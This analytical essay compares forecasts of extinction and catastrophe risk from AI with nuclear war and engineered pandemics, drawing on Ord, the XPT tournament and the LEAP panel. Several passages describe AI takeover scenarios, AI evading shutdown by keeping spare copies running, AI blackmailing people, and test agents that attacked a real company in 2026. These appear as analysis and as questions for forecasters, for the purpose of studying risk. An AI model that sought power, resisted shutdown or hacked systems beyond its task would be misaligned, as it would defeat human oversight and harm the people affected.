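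They also argue that there would be no second attempt. Researchers can test safety methods on systems too weak to take over, but a method that works on those may fail the first time it is used on a system that can. This is their best argument against relying on warnings and gradual correction. It is less convincing as a proof of extinction, because it leaves open how strange the AI's goals would be. Greenblatt, who takes the danger of a takeover seriously, finds it implausible that everyone would almost certainly die.

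The claim in Yudkowsky and Soares's title is also conditional. Someone who fully believed it, but saw only a 50% chance that anyone would build a superintelligence this century, would put the risk at 50%. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to agree to stop such work, and the risk would be much lower if governments did.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for the other extreme in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because companies and governments need time to reorganise around a new technology. They distinguish what an AI can do from the power that people give it. A company can restrict a system's access, monitor what it does and keep a way to shut it down, even if it does not know whether the system's goals are safe. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that companies would hand important decisions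 to an AI before it had proved reliable in less important ones. They regard a catastrophe from misaligned AI as a speculative risk and do not give a probability for it.

In Carlsmith's terms, Narayanan and Kapoor mainly dispute the fourth and fifth steps, because they expect people to limit the damage long before it costs a trillion dollars. Their argument is persuasive about how a careful hospital or bank would use AI, but less so about a company or country that thinks it is in a race. Rendall and colleagues expect such a race to lower safety standards and cite the Trump administration's promise to remove regulations it considers unnecessary.

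### What the evidence of 2025 and 2026 changes

Carlsmith's first two steps look much more likely now than they did in 2021. Companies sell AI systems that plan and carry out long tasks, so there is clearly an incentive to build them. Rendall and his co-authors think AI may have begun to speed up its own progress, because programs that write code now play such a large part in developing it. Raising both steps to 95% and leaving the other four alone increases Carlsmith's total from 5.1% to 8.9%. Raising Fodor's first step, the arrival of powerful AI, to 95% brings his total only to about 0.1%, because his doubts were mainly about later steps.

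Early arrival may affect the third step as well. One reason Carlsmith gave for hope was that researchers might have 50 years to learn how to make these systems safe. They will have much less time if the systems arrive in the 2020s.

In July 2026, AI agents under test attacked the systems of a real company. This is evidence about the third and fourth steps, because the agents did serious harm that their developer had not intended and that the precautions around the test did not prevent. It is less clear how much the attack shows about a takeover, partly because the damage was far less than a trillion dollars. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) also separates two claims that Carlsmith combines, that some capable systems will have goals that conflict with ours and that they will seek power to achieve those goals. An agent can break into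 a computer to help with its current task without seeking lasting control over anyone.

People discovered the attack and contained the agents, which is the kind of correction that Carlsmith hoped for and that Narayanan and Kapoor expect. The fifth step depends partly on whether it leads to lasting changes. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), by September lawmakers, investors and millions of other people were asking why companies were racing to build something their own researchers feared. That makes a stronger response more likely, though public alarm may fade, and a more capable system might hide its failures better.

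The events of 2025 and 2026 provide little evidence about whether an AI in control would let people live. Greenblatt's 85% and his reader's 10% to 15% are both guesses about the motives of systems nobody has built yet.

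## What do people say when asked about both risks?

If an AI estimate comes from one author and a nuclear estimate from another, the difference between them may partly reflect how pessimistic each author is. Asking the same people about both risks avoids this problem. A pessimist may give high estimates for everything, but the ratio between her answers still shows which risk she thinks is greater.

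### An Oxford conference and Toby Ord's table

In July 2008, people at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford gave their best guesses, in an informal survey, of the chance of various disasters before 2100 at three levels of severity. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the medians, some of which are shown here.

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction |
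|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Largest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |

The respondents gave nuclear war a 10% chance of killing a billion people and a 1% chance of killing everyone. They gave AI a 5% chance of each, as if any AI able to kill a billion people would go on to kill the rest. They put the chance of extinction from all causes at 19%. They gave all wars together a 4% chance of causing extinction, so they presumably had weapons other than nuclear ones in mind as well.

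Sandberg and Bostrom advise treating the results with caution, and they do not say how many people answered. They left out blank answers, but some people may have left blanks to mean zero, which would make the medians too high. They also mention unpacking bias, the tendency to give a higher total estimate when a danger is split into named parts.

Ord's table in *The Precipice* gives one philosopher's judgement of the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years.

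| Cause | Chance |
|---|---|
| AI that is not aligned with human values | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made threats | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made threats | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and exploding stars | 1 in 10,000 |
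| **Total** | **1 in 6** |

AI is three times as dangerous as the next cause in the table. Its lead over all the other human-made causes combined is much smaller. If those six are independent, they come to 8.7%, against 10% for AI. (A few of them are hard to blame on people. Ord's "other" row includes hostile aliens.)

Ord says that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. The risk from AI could then be anywhere from 3% to 30%, and the risk from engineered pandemics from 1% to 10%, so either could be the greater risk. The range for nuclear war, 0.03% to 0.3%, is well below the range for AI. With this margin of error, his estimates also don't settle whether AI is a greater risk than all the human causes together.

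*Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* questions whether anyone can estimate these risks confidently to within a factor of three. It also points out that Ord does not say exactly what his AI row covers. He writes mainly about a system that seizes control, then mentions a slow handover of power to AI and deliberate misuse as "other threats". If the 10% includes misuse, part of it is risk from people using AI to do harm.

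### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022 to get more careful answers than a conference questionnaire could give. The 169 participants included 89 superforecasters, recruited with the help of the forecasting company Good Judgment, and 80 experts. The Institute found the experts by advertising and by contacting university departments, laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk. Bridget Williams warns in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that people recruited in this way may not be typical of their fields.

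The tournament had four stages. Participants first made their own forecasts and wrote down their reasons. Later they joined teams and tried to change one another's minds. Each team wrote a document giving the best case for its median forecast and the arguments for higher and lower ones. Participants could revise their forecasts throughout. The medians given here come from the final stage, except those from a separate survey.

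Good forecasts of extinction are hard to reward because nobody would be alive to receive a prize. The organisers therefore offered prizes for persuasive written arguments, and for dates after 2030 they used "reciprocal scoring", in which each participant gave her own forecast and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. Suppose a participant thinks AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone but predicts that the median superforecaster will say 1%. If the median turns out to be 0.4%, her prediction of 1% scores better than a prediction of 5%, and her own forecast of 20% doesn't lower her score. This gives participants a reason to understand people who disagree with them, but it doesn't directly reward being right about extinction.

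The superforecasters gave these medians for AI and nuclear weapons, according to the summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the Institute:

| Superforecasters' medians | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe from nuclear weapons | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |
| Global catastrophe from AI | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

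For engineered pathogens, they gave a 0.8% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.01% chance of extinction. The organisers asked about pathogens in a separate survey and did not ask for reasons, because they feared that discussion might produce ideas useful to someone planning an attack.

### Why AI and nuclear weapons change places

To the superforecasters, nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a global catastrophe by 2100, while AI was five times as likely to cause extinction. There is no contradiction, because the chance of extinction also depends on how often a catastrophe leaves no survivors. Dividing the second median by the first gives a rough idea of what they thought about that:

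AI: 0.38% ÷ 2.13% ≈ 18%

Nuclear weapons: 0.074% ÷ 4% ≈ 1.9%

Respondents thought an AI catastrophe was about half as likely as a nuclear one but nearly ten times as likely to kill everyone, which makes extinction from AI about five times as likely as extinction from a nuclear catastrophe. Their estimates imply that a catastrophe caused by engineered pathogens would have about a 1.3% chance of killing everyone.

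In explaining their low figure for nuclear war, the forecasters wrote that a war between great powers would hit the northern hemisphere hardest, and that nobody would aim a missile at the Arctic tundra or a remote Pacific island. Many thought that killing even a tenth of humanity would take either many weapons aimed at cities or a severe nuclear winter. The forecasters disagreed about how likely such a winter was. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, that disagreement accounted for much of the difference between the high and low forecasts.

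AI might be deadlier because, as *the extinction tournament* suggests, it could hunt down survivors on purpose. Several teams doubted that it would, because people in remote places would be no threat to it and finding them all would take a lot of resources. But some forecasters, like Greenblatt, imagined an AI that made the planet uninhabitable for its own purposes, which would also kill people on the islands that a nuclear war would miss.

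An AI that deliberately killed 800 million people, while armies and governments were trying to stop it, could probably kill the rest as well. The 2008 respondents may have reasoned like this when they gave AI 5% for both outcomes. The superforecasters' 18% shows that they also expected other kinds of AI catastrophe. For example, an AI might help terrorists start a plague, or fight a war against people and lose.

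The comparison also depends on the date. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were ten times as likely as AI to cause extinction by 2030, since the weapons already existed and AI powerful enough to kill everyone did not. For extinction by 2050, they thought AI was three times as likely a cause as nuclear weapons. They considered nuclear weapons the more likely cause of a global catastrophe at every date, but the ratio fell from fifty to one for 2030 to less than two to one for 2100.

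### What the specialists said

The tournament's specialists were more pessimistic, each about their own subject.

| Specialists' medians to 2100 | Number who answered | Global catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, on AI | 30 (29 on extinction) | 12% | 3% |
| Nuclear experts, on nuclear weapons | 13 | 8% | 0.55% |
| Biological experts, on engineered pathogens | 7 | 3% | 1% |

In this table, AI ranks first for both outcomes. But the table compares AI experts' views of AI with nuclear experts' views of nuclear weapons, and a common survey was supposed to avoid comparing different groups. AI may rank first simply because AI experts are more easily alarmed than nuclear experts.

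Other experts in the tournament also forecast nuclear risk, which gives a partial check on the nuclear experts' figures. Specialists in other fields gave the same 8% for a nuclear catastrophe but a lower 0.19% for extinction. General specialists in existential risk gave about 7% and 0.7%. Even the highest of these nuclear extinction figures is less than a quarter of the AI experts' 3%. Unusual calm among nuclear experts therefore does not seem to explain the low nuclear figure, but the AI figure could still be high because AI experts are unusually worried.

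The figure for engineered pathogens is the least reliable of the three. Fourteen biological experts took part, but only seven completed the final survey. The experts' median estimate of extinction risk rose slightly during the tournament, while the superforecasters' fell to about a tenth of its initial value, leaving the two medians a hundredfold apart.

The Institute also surveyed 478 college graduates, who put the chance of nuclear weapons causing a global catastrophe by 2100 at 10%, and of their causing extinction at 2%. These estimates are higher than those of any group in the tournament, though the public's answers to such questions depend heavily on the wording.

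The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, from all causes combined. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Karger and colleagues found that months of argument did little to bring the two groups' forecasts closer. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the groups have since been about equally accurate on 38 short-term questions.

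After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070. They defined it as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or that transforms the world as much as this would. On that assumption, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the median AI expert at 6%. Hadshar compares these figures with the same people's earlier forecasts of extinction caused by AI, which were 0.225% and 2%, and concludes that the superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate.

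That conclusion is doubtful because the two questions were different. The second, as she quotes it, asked about human extinction without naming a cause. The tournament's medians for extinction from all causes, without any assumption about AGI, were already 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts. Some or all of the apparent rise could therefore come from asking about every cause instead of one. The groups that answered were not identical, though, so this does not prove that assuming AGI made no difference to their forecasts.

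### The expert panel of 2026

The tournament's forecasts predate the release of ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, described in its *Introducing LEAP*. In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the panel answered questions about global catastrophes. Its answers give the most recent detailed comparison of AI with other causes.

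Participants considered two possible futures. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. For each future, the panel estimated the chance of an AI-related global catastrophe, with the same threshold as in the tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' medians:

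| AI-related global catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI advances slowly | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI advances rapidly | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress makes the risk through 2100 five times as high. Optimists and pessimists on the panel both thought that faster progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and frighten governments into acting.

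In the rapid future, the experts' figures imply a risk of about 0.2% a year between 2030 and 2050, given that no catastrophe has happened yet, and about 0.1% a year between 2050 and 2100. The experts therefore seem to expect the most dangerous period to come fairly soon after AI overtakes people, though the 5% risk in the second half of the century is still substantial.

The panel also estimated the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause. In the rapid future, the median expert put it at 15% by 2100. The Institute calculated AI's share of the risk by dividing each respondent's figure for AI by the same respondent's figure for all causes. The median share was 67% in the rapid future and about 30% in the slow one.

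In the rapid future, dividing the two medians, 10% by 15%, gives the same 67%. This does not always work, as an example with three invented respondents shows.

| Invented respondent | Risk from AI | Risk from all causes | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| Second | 10% | 12% | 83% |
| Third | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| **Median** | **10%** | **12%** | **50%** |

Dividing the median AI risk by the median total risk gives 83%, but the median share is 50%. Each median is calculated separately, so the medians need not fit together as one person's answers would. For the same reason, one can't divide the experts' median AI risk in the slow future (2%) by their median share (30%) and conclude that their median for all causes was about 7%.

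The median share is the better measure of what a typical expert thinks about AI's part in the danger, because each share is calculated from one person's own answers. It still depends on what people count as an AI catastrophe. Experts who gave AI a large share argued that it was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. Those who gave it a small share rejected this and treated the other causes as substantial dangers in their own right.

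Some of this disagreement may only be about how to classify mixed cases, such as a war over AI or a pathogen designed with AI's help. The gap between the panel's answers for the two futures is harder to explain this way, because the same experts answered for both. Still, more of the catastrophes in the rapid future would probably involve AI, so classification could explain part of the gap.

Whether AI ranks above nuclear war on these figures depends on how likely rapid progress is. The tournament's superforecasters put the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, and its nuclear experts put it at 8%. AI's 2% in the slow future is below both, and its 10% in the rapid future is above both. Suppose that someone accepts the panel's medians and, for simplicity, treats the two futures as the only possibilities. If *q* is the chance of the rapid one, the risk from AI is 10*q* + 2(1 − *q*) per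 cent. It passes 4% when *q* reaches a quarter, and 8% when *q* reaches three-quarters. (The real answer would also need to allow for futures in between, and for any effect of AI on the risk of nuclear war.)

These answers all come from experts. The Institute's summary does not give the superforecasters' or the public's medians for global catastrophe, but it does give them for a disaster much smaller than the death of 800 million people: an AI-driven event before the end of 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance, the median expert 62%, and the median member of the public 35%. The superforecasters were therefore more pessimistic than the experts, whereas in the tournament they were less pessimistic about AI. Participants most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure,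 or from cyberattacks.

The panel's shares are also for global catastrophe, and AI's share of extinction risk could be quite different. The tournament's results give a rough way to estimate it. The superforecasters' medians imply that 18% of AI catastrophes and 2% of nuclear catastrophes would kill everyone. If those rates held, and the 2% applied to all non-AI catastrophes, AI would account for about 79% of the extinction risk in the slow future, where it accounts for about 30% of the catastrophe risk.

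The experts' medians give a less clear result. They imply that about 25% of AI catastrophes and 7% of nuclear ones would kill everyone, which makes AI's share of the extinction risk about 60% if the other catastrophes are all nuclear. But the seven biological experts gave engineered pathogens a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe and a 1% chance of causing extinction, which implies that one in three of those catastrophes would kill everyone. If half of the catastrophes without AI were engineered pandemics with those odds, AI's share would fall to about 35%. The answer for a slow future therefore depends largely on whether an engineered pandemic would leave survivors.

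### Other recent figures

The website Metaculus combines predictions from anyone with an account. In summer 2022, its forecast was a 30% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100, more than three times the tournament superforecasters' figure, and a 6% chance of one caused by AI. *The extinction tournament* reports that a year later the figures were 38% and 15%, and suggests that the site attracts people who already worry about existential risk. AI's share of the total roughly doubled, from a fifth to about two-fifths, in a year when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out.

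AI accounted for about 3 points of Metaculus's 5% figure from March 2026, more than all other causes combined. The 5% covers only extinction or something close to it, so it is not a fall from 38%.

A February 2026 survey of 59 specialists in existential risk found a much higher median estimate of 25% for human extinction or disempowerment. Including disempowerment would tend to raise the figure. The survey did not split the estimate by cause, so it does not show whether these specialists fear AI more than nuclear war or disease.

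### The estimates side by side

The next table puts the main figures together. Except for Ord's and Metaculus's, they are medians.

| Source | Outcome | AI | Nuclear war | Engineered pandemic | All causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, conference participants, 2008 | A billion dead by 2100 | 5% | 10% | 10% | – |
| Same survey | Extinction by 2100 | 5% | 1% | 2% | 19% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 10% | 0.1% | 3.3% | 17% |
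| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | Global catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 4% | 0.8% | 9% |
| Same group | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.074% | 0.01% | 1% |
| XPT experts, each on their own field, 2022 | Global catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 8% | 3% | 20% |
| Same groups | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.55% | 1% | 6% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, rapid progress | Global catastrophe by 2100 | 10% | – | – | 15% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, slow progress | Global catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | – | – | – |
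| Metaculus, March 2026 | Extinction or close to it | 3% | – | – | 5% |
| 59 specialists, February 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment | – | – | – | 25% |

The three groups that forecast extinction from both AI and nuclear war gave surprisingly similar ratios between the two risks. In the 2008 survey, AI is five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. The ratio is about five for the superforecasters and five and a half for the experts, even though the experts' figures for each risk are seven or eight times the superforecasters'. Ord's ratio is a hundred to one, but his figure for nuclear war is close to the superforecasters', so he differs from them mainly about AI. Part of that difference may arise because his estimates cover a broader outcome than extinction.

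There is less agreement about engineered pandemics. The 2008 respondents, Ord and the tournament's experts all rated AI two and a half to three times as dangerous as engineered pandemics. The superforecasters rated it 38 times as dangerous, because they thought a designed disease was very unlikely to kill everyone.

The table gives much weaker support to the claim that AI is more dangerous than everything else put together. For the gravest outcome that each source considers, AI has about 60% of the total according to Ord and Metaculus, and half according to the tournament's experts. It has less than two-fifths according to the superforecasters, and about a quarter according to the 2008 respondents. (These shares divide one median by another, except for Ord's and Metaculus's, so they are approximate.)

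Humans do not account for all of the risk outside AI's share. The superforecasters' medians for extinction from AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and other natural causes add up to 0.47%, while their median for extinction from any cause is 1%. The gap may not be real, because medians need not add up and the organisers asked for the total separately. If it is, more than half of the risk that superforecasters see comes from something the tournament did not ask about by name.

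## Why do informed forecasters disagree, and does accuracy settle it?

The tournament's AI experts thought extinction from AI was about eight times as likely as its superforecasters did, and months of argument hardly changed the gap. To find out why, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an "adversarial collaboration" in April and May 2023, in which people who disagreed worked together to identify the evidence that would bring them closer. Open Philanthropy supported it with a $150,000 grant.

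### Eleven worried people and eleven sceptics

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues chose 22 participants for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, eleven sceptics and eleven who were "concerned". The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%.

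Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The project defined existential catastrophe more narrowly than Ord does, as either extinction or a collapse that keeps the world's population below one million, or its yearly output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive in a working economy would not count.

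| Group | Median at the start | Median after eight weeks | Range after eight weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.1% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

Even the most worried sceptic ended with a lower estimate than the least worried member of the concerned group. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, so the sceptics' arguments probably had little to do with it.

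The organisers tested four explanations for the disagreement. The groups might not have understood each other's arguments, or might have expected different events by 2030. They might have agreed about the near future but not about the decades after it, or held different views of the world that went well beyond AI.

Misunderstanding does not seem to explain much of the disagreement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. When the organisers asked everyone for the best arguments on each side, the two groups gave similar lists. Both named the difficulty of killing everyone as a leading reason for doubt, and the difficulty of aligning AI with human wishes as a leading reason for worry. Karger told 80,000 Hours that he saw no evidence that even a thousand hours would have resolved the disagreement.

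### What could change their minds by 2030

The organisers and participants came up with about 250 ideas for events that might change people's minds, and turned the most promising into forecasting questions. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and what they would think about AI risk if it happened.

The question that most reduced the expected disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". METR is an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities.

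Rosenberg and colleagues work through the effect for one pair of participants in the middle of the range. The sceptic puts the risk at 0.2% and the concerned participant at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If METR reports these abilities, the concerned participant goes up to 30.5%, the sceptic barely moves, and the gap widens to 30.3 points. If it doesn't, the concerned participant comes down to 19.4% and the gap narrows to 19.2. Between them, the pair give METR's finding about a 22% chance, so the gap they should expect is

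22% × 30.3 + 78% × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points

This is only 1.2 points smaller than the present gap, according to Rosenberg and colleagues. The gap narrows only if METR finds nothing.

No single event could have done much more, given how confident the sceptics were. A consistent forecaster's estimate today is the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can therefore give at most a 10% chance of it rising to 1%, because 10% × 1% is already 0.1%. Evidence can still be useful, despite the small effect of the 2030 questions. The median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold after such a finding by METR, but they gave that finding only a 1% chance.

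The two groups would also respond to different news. The next table gives each group's median risk estimate if a given event happens by 2030. Their starting medians were 25% and 0.1%.

| If this happens by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the three abilities | 25% | 1% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their own risk estimates | 6% | 0.1% |
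| Experts chosen by the concerned group accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 2% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 28% | 1% |
| Major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 40% | 0.2% |

The most informative event for each group was a change of mind among people like themselves. The median sceptic would not change their forecast at all if leading safety researchers became much less worried. The answer about war also matters to the comparison between AI and human risks, because it makes a human disaster a risk factor for an AI one. Karger's explanation is that a war between major powers might make them invest heavily in AI, as the Second World War led to heavy investment in nuclear weapons.

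These answers are not very stable. The concerned group was asked to estimate the risk if two incidents occurred in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people. After about ten minutes' thought, their median estimate was 37%. When they spent about an hour on a similar question, it was 17%. They had first judged that such incidents would raise the risk, but now judged that they would lower it, perhaps by frightening governments into acting.

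### Have the decisive questions been answered?

METR does not seem to have reported all three abilities by October 2026, and the question remains open until the end of 2030. Judges may also disagree about what the question's wording requires. One might count an AI as avoiding shutdown if it rents computers from several companies and a spare copy starts whenever someone shuts one down. A stricter judge might require it to break into well-guarded computer centres and survive there.

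Another of the questions that mattered most to the sceptics is whether developers will try to disable an AI system that cost at least $10 million after it shows "power-seeking behavior", which includes hacking on its own initiative. This question may be closer to an answer, because the agents that attacked a real company in July 2026 seem to have shown such behaviour. Whether their developer disabled the system or only contained it is debatable. The median concerned participant had given such an event a 30% chance by 2030, and the median sceptic 5%. But even a clear yes would only raise the median sceptic's estimate from 0.1% to 0.2%.

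### Timing and resilience

Both groups thought powerful AI would probably be developed by 2100. They defined it as AI that outperforms people at mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The median sceptic put the chance at 90%, and the median concerned participant put it at 88%.

The concerned participants and the sceptics disagreed about how soon AI would matter. The concerned group's median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Three sceptics said it would never happen. The sceptics argued that the last few per cent of tasks might need people for a long time, as driving has, and that machines would be slower to master physical work. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, while the concerned group gave 4%. The concerned participants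 expected AI to speed up its own development, and thought it could act in the physical world without better robots by persuading, paying or blackmailing people.

At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes that AI or its misuse might cause over the next thousand years. These included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale.

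| At least one of these outcomes | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to almost 40% because medians need not add up.) 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) takes this to show that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe. That is true, and it suggests that much of the dispute is about timing. But the agreement is weaker than the totals of 40% and 30% make it look, because a sceptic could reach 30% by expecting centuries of misery under AI-assisted governments, with no extinction at all. On extinction before 2100, the groups remained very far apart:

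| Extinction by 2100 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes it intentionally | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes it unintentionally | 3% | 0.01% |
| People cause it by misusing AI | 0.5% | 0.03% |

If one adds the medians, misuse makes up about half of the sceptics' total AI risk and only about 3% of the concerned group's. A rule that assigns blame by intention would count those shares as human risk and the rest as AI risk.

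The two groups still disagreed when the question did not depend on whether a few people would survive on remote islands. The concerned group gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the sceptics gave 1%. The sceptics thought that many things would have to go wrong before that happened, and that people would notice and respond, while the concerned group thought many things would have to go right to prevent it. The sceptics found it extraordinary to claim that AI would soon end a species that has lasted hundreds of thousands of years, whereas the concerned group found it extraordinary to claim that people could go on living safely beside something smarter than themselves.

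### People who worry about one risk tend to worry about others

Participants in the 2022 tournament who gave a high estimate for one danger tended to give high estimates for the others. Karger suggested to 80,000 Hours that this may reflect a belief about how fragile or resilient the world is, for example whether regulators usually respond well to new dangers. If so, a forecaster's high estimate for AI may depend partly on how much they trust institutions, as well as on their view of AI itself.

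A forecaster's view of how well governments handle crises affects the size of her estimates more than their order. If two forecasters differ only in that one thinks governments are five times as likely to mishandle any crisis, her estimates for AI and nuclear war will both be about five times as high as the other's, and the ratio between them will be the same. Her two high estimates also shouldn't count as separate warnings, because they share an assumption.

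General pessimism can explain only part of the disagreement about AI. The tournament's experts gave probabilities of extinction seven or eight times as high as the superforecasters' for both AI and nuclear weapons, which fits a general difference in pessimism. For global catastrophe, the experts' probabilities were nearly six times as high for AI but only twice as high for nuclear weapons, so some of the disagreement must be about AI itself. The 250-fold gap at the start of the 2023 project is poor evidence either way, because the organisers chose people who disagreed about AI.

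### The test of accuracy

If one group had predicted the near future much better than the other, that would be a reason to trust it more about the distant future. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes forecasting tournaments that keep "rigorous accountability for short-term accuracy" for all participants.

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened on three standard tests and in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

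| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, together they would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But better language models improved all four results, so it is more reasonable to treat them as closer to a single piece of evidence, which favours the experts by a factor of perhaps two to four.

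The experts lost this advantage on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Companies captured 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year. Both groups had expected far more, and the experts' forecast was again further off.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical forecaster did no better than a simple rule that assumes nothing will change, or one that assumes current trends will continue.

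People's accuracy was also almost uncorrelated with their estimates of the long-term risks. So their track records give little support to either the superforecasters' low figures for extinction or the experts' high ones.

The test was weak because it covered only three years and many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Anyone who expected little to change would have done well on those. Superforecasters' record also comes mostly from short-term questions, which are a very different task from forecasting the year 2100. When the company Good Judgment compared them with other participants in an online competition, the average question was open for 214 days.

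The test shows that AI advanced faster than superforecasters had expected, and they seem to have taken this into account. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median superforecaster and the median expert both give an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, superforecasters expect it in 2047 and experts in 2050. Among people who had also answered nine months earlier, superforecasters' estimates of AI's impact by 2040 rose about twice as much as experts' did.

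Superforecasters on this panel no longer expect slower AI progress than experts do. This does not show that they now see a higher risk of extinction, because in 2023 both sides already agreed that powerful AI would arrive this century and still disagreed about the danger by a factor of more than a hundred.

More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the experts gave it 9%.

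### Predicting other people's answers

For the tournament's long-term questions, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting one another's answers. The idea is that if the others are careful and well informed, the best way to predict their answers is to think hard about the question itself. Participants who scored well tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk, which might seem to support the sceptics.

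One objection is that superforecasters form a small community and many know one another. They may be good at guessing each other's answers because they know how their friends think, rather than because they understand AI.

People also tend to assume that others think as they do. Suppose the median superforecaster's estimate is 0.4%. A participant who believes 0.3% and assumes that others agree will score very well, while one who believes 20% and assumes the same will score badly. When the typical answer is low, the method therefore favours people with low estimates, whether or not they understand the risk better.

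The Forecasting Research Institute asked its newer expert panel what share of panellists would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly, and the average expert's answer was 23%. The Institute first reported this as the probability of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after critics objected. An expected share and a probability can be very different. If every expert were certain that 23% of the panel would choose that description, they would all put the probability of a majority choosing it at zero.

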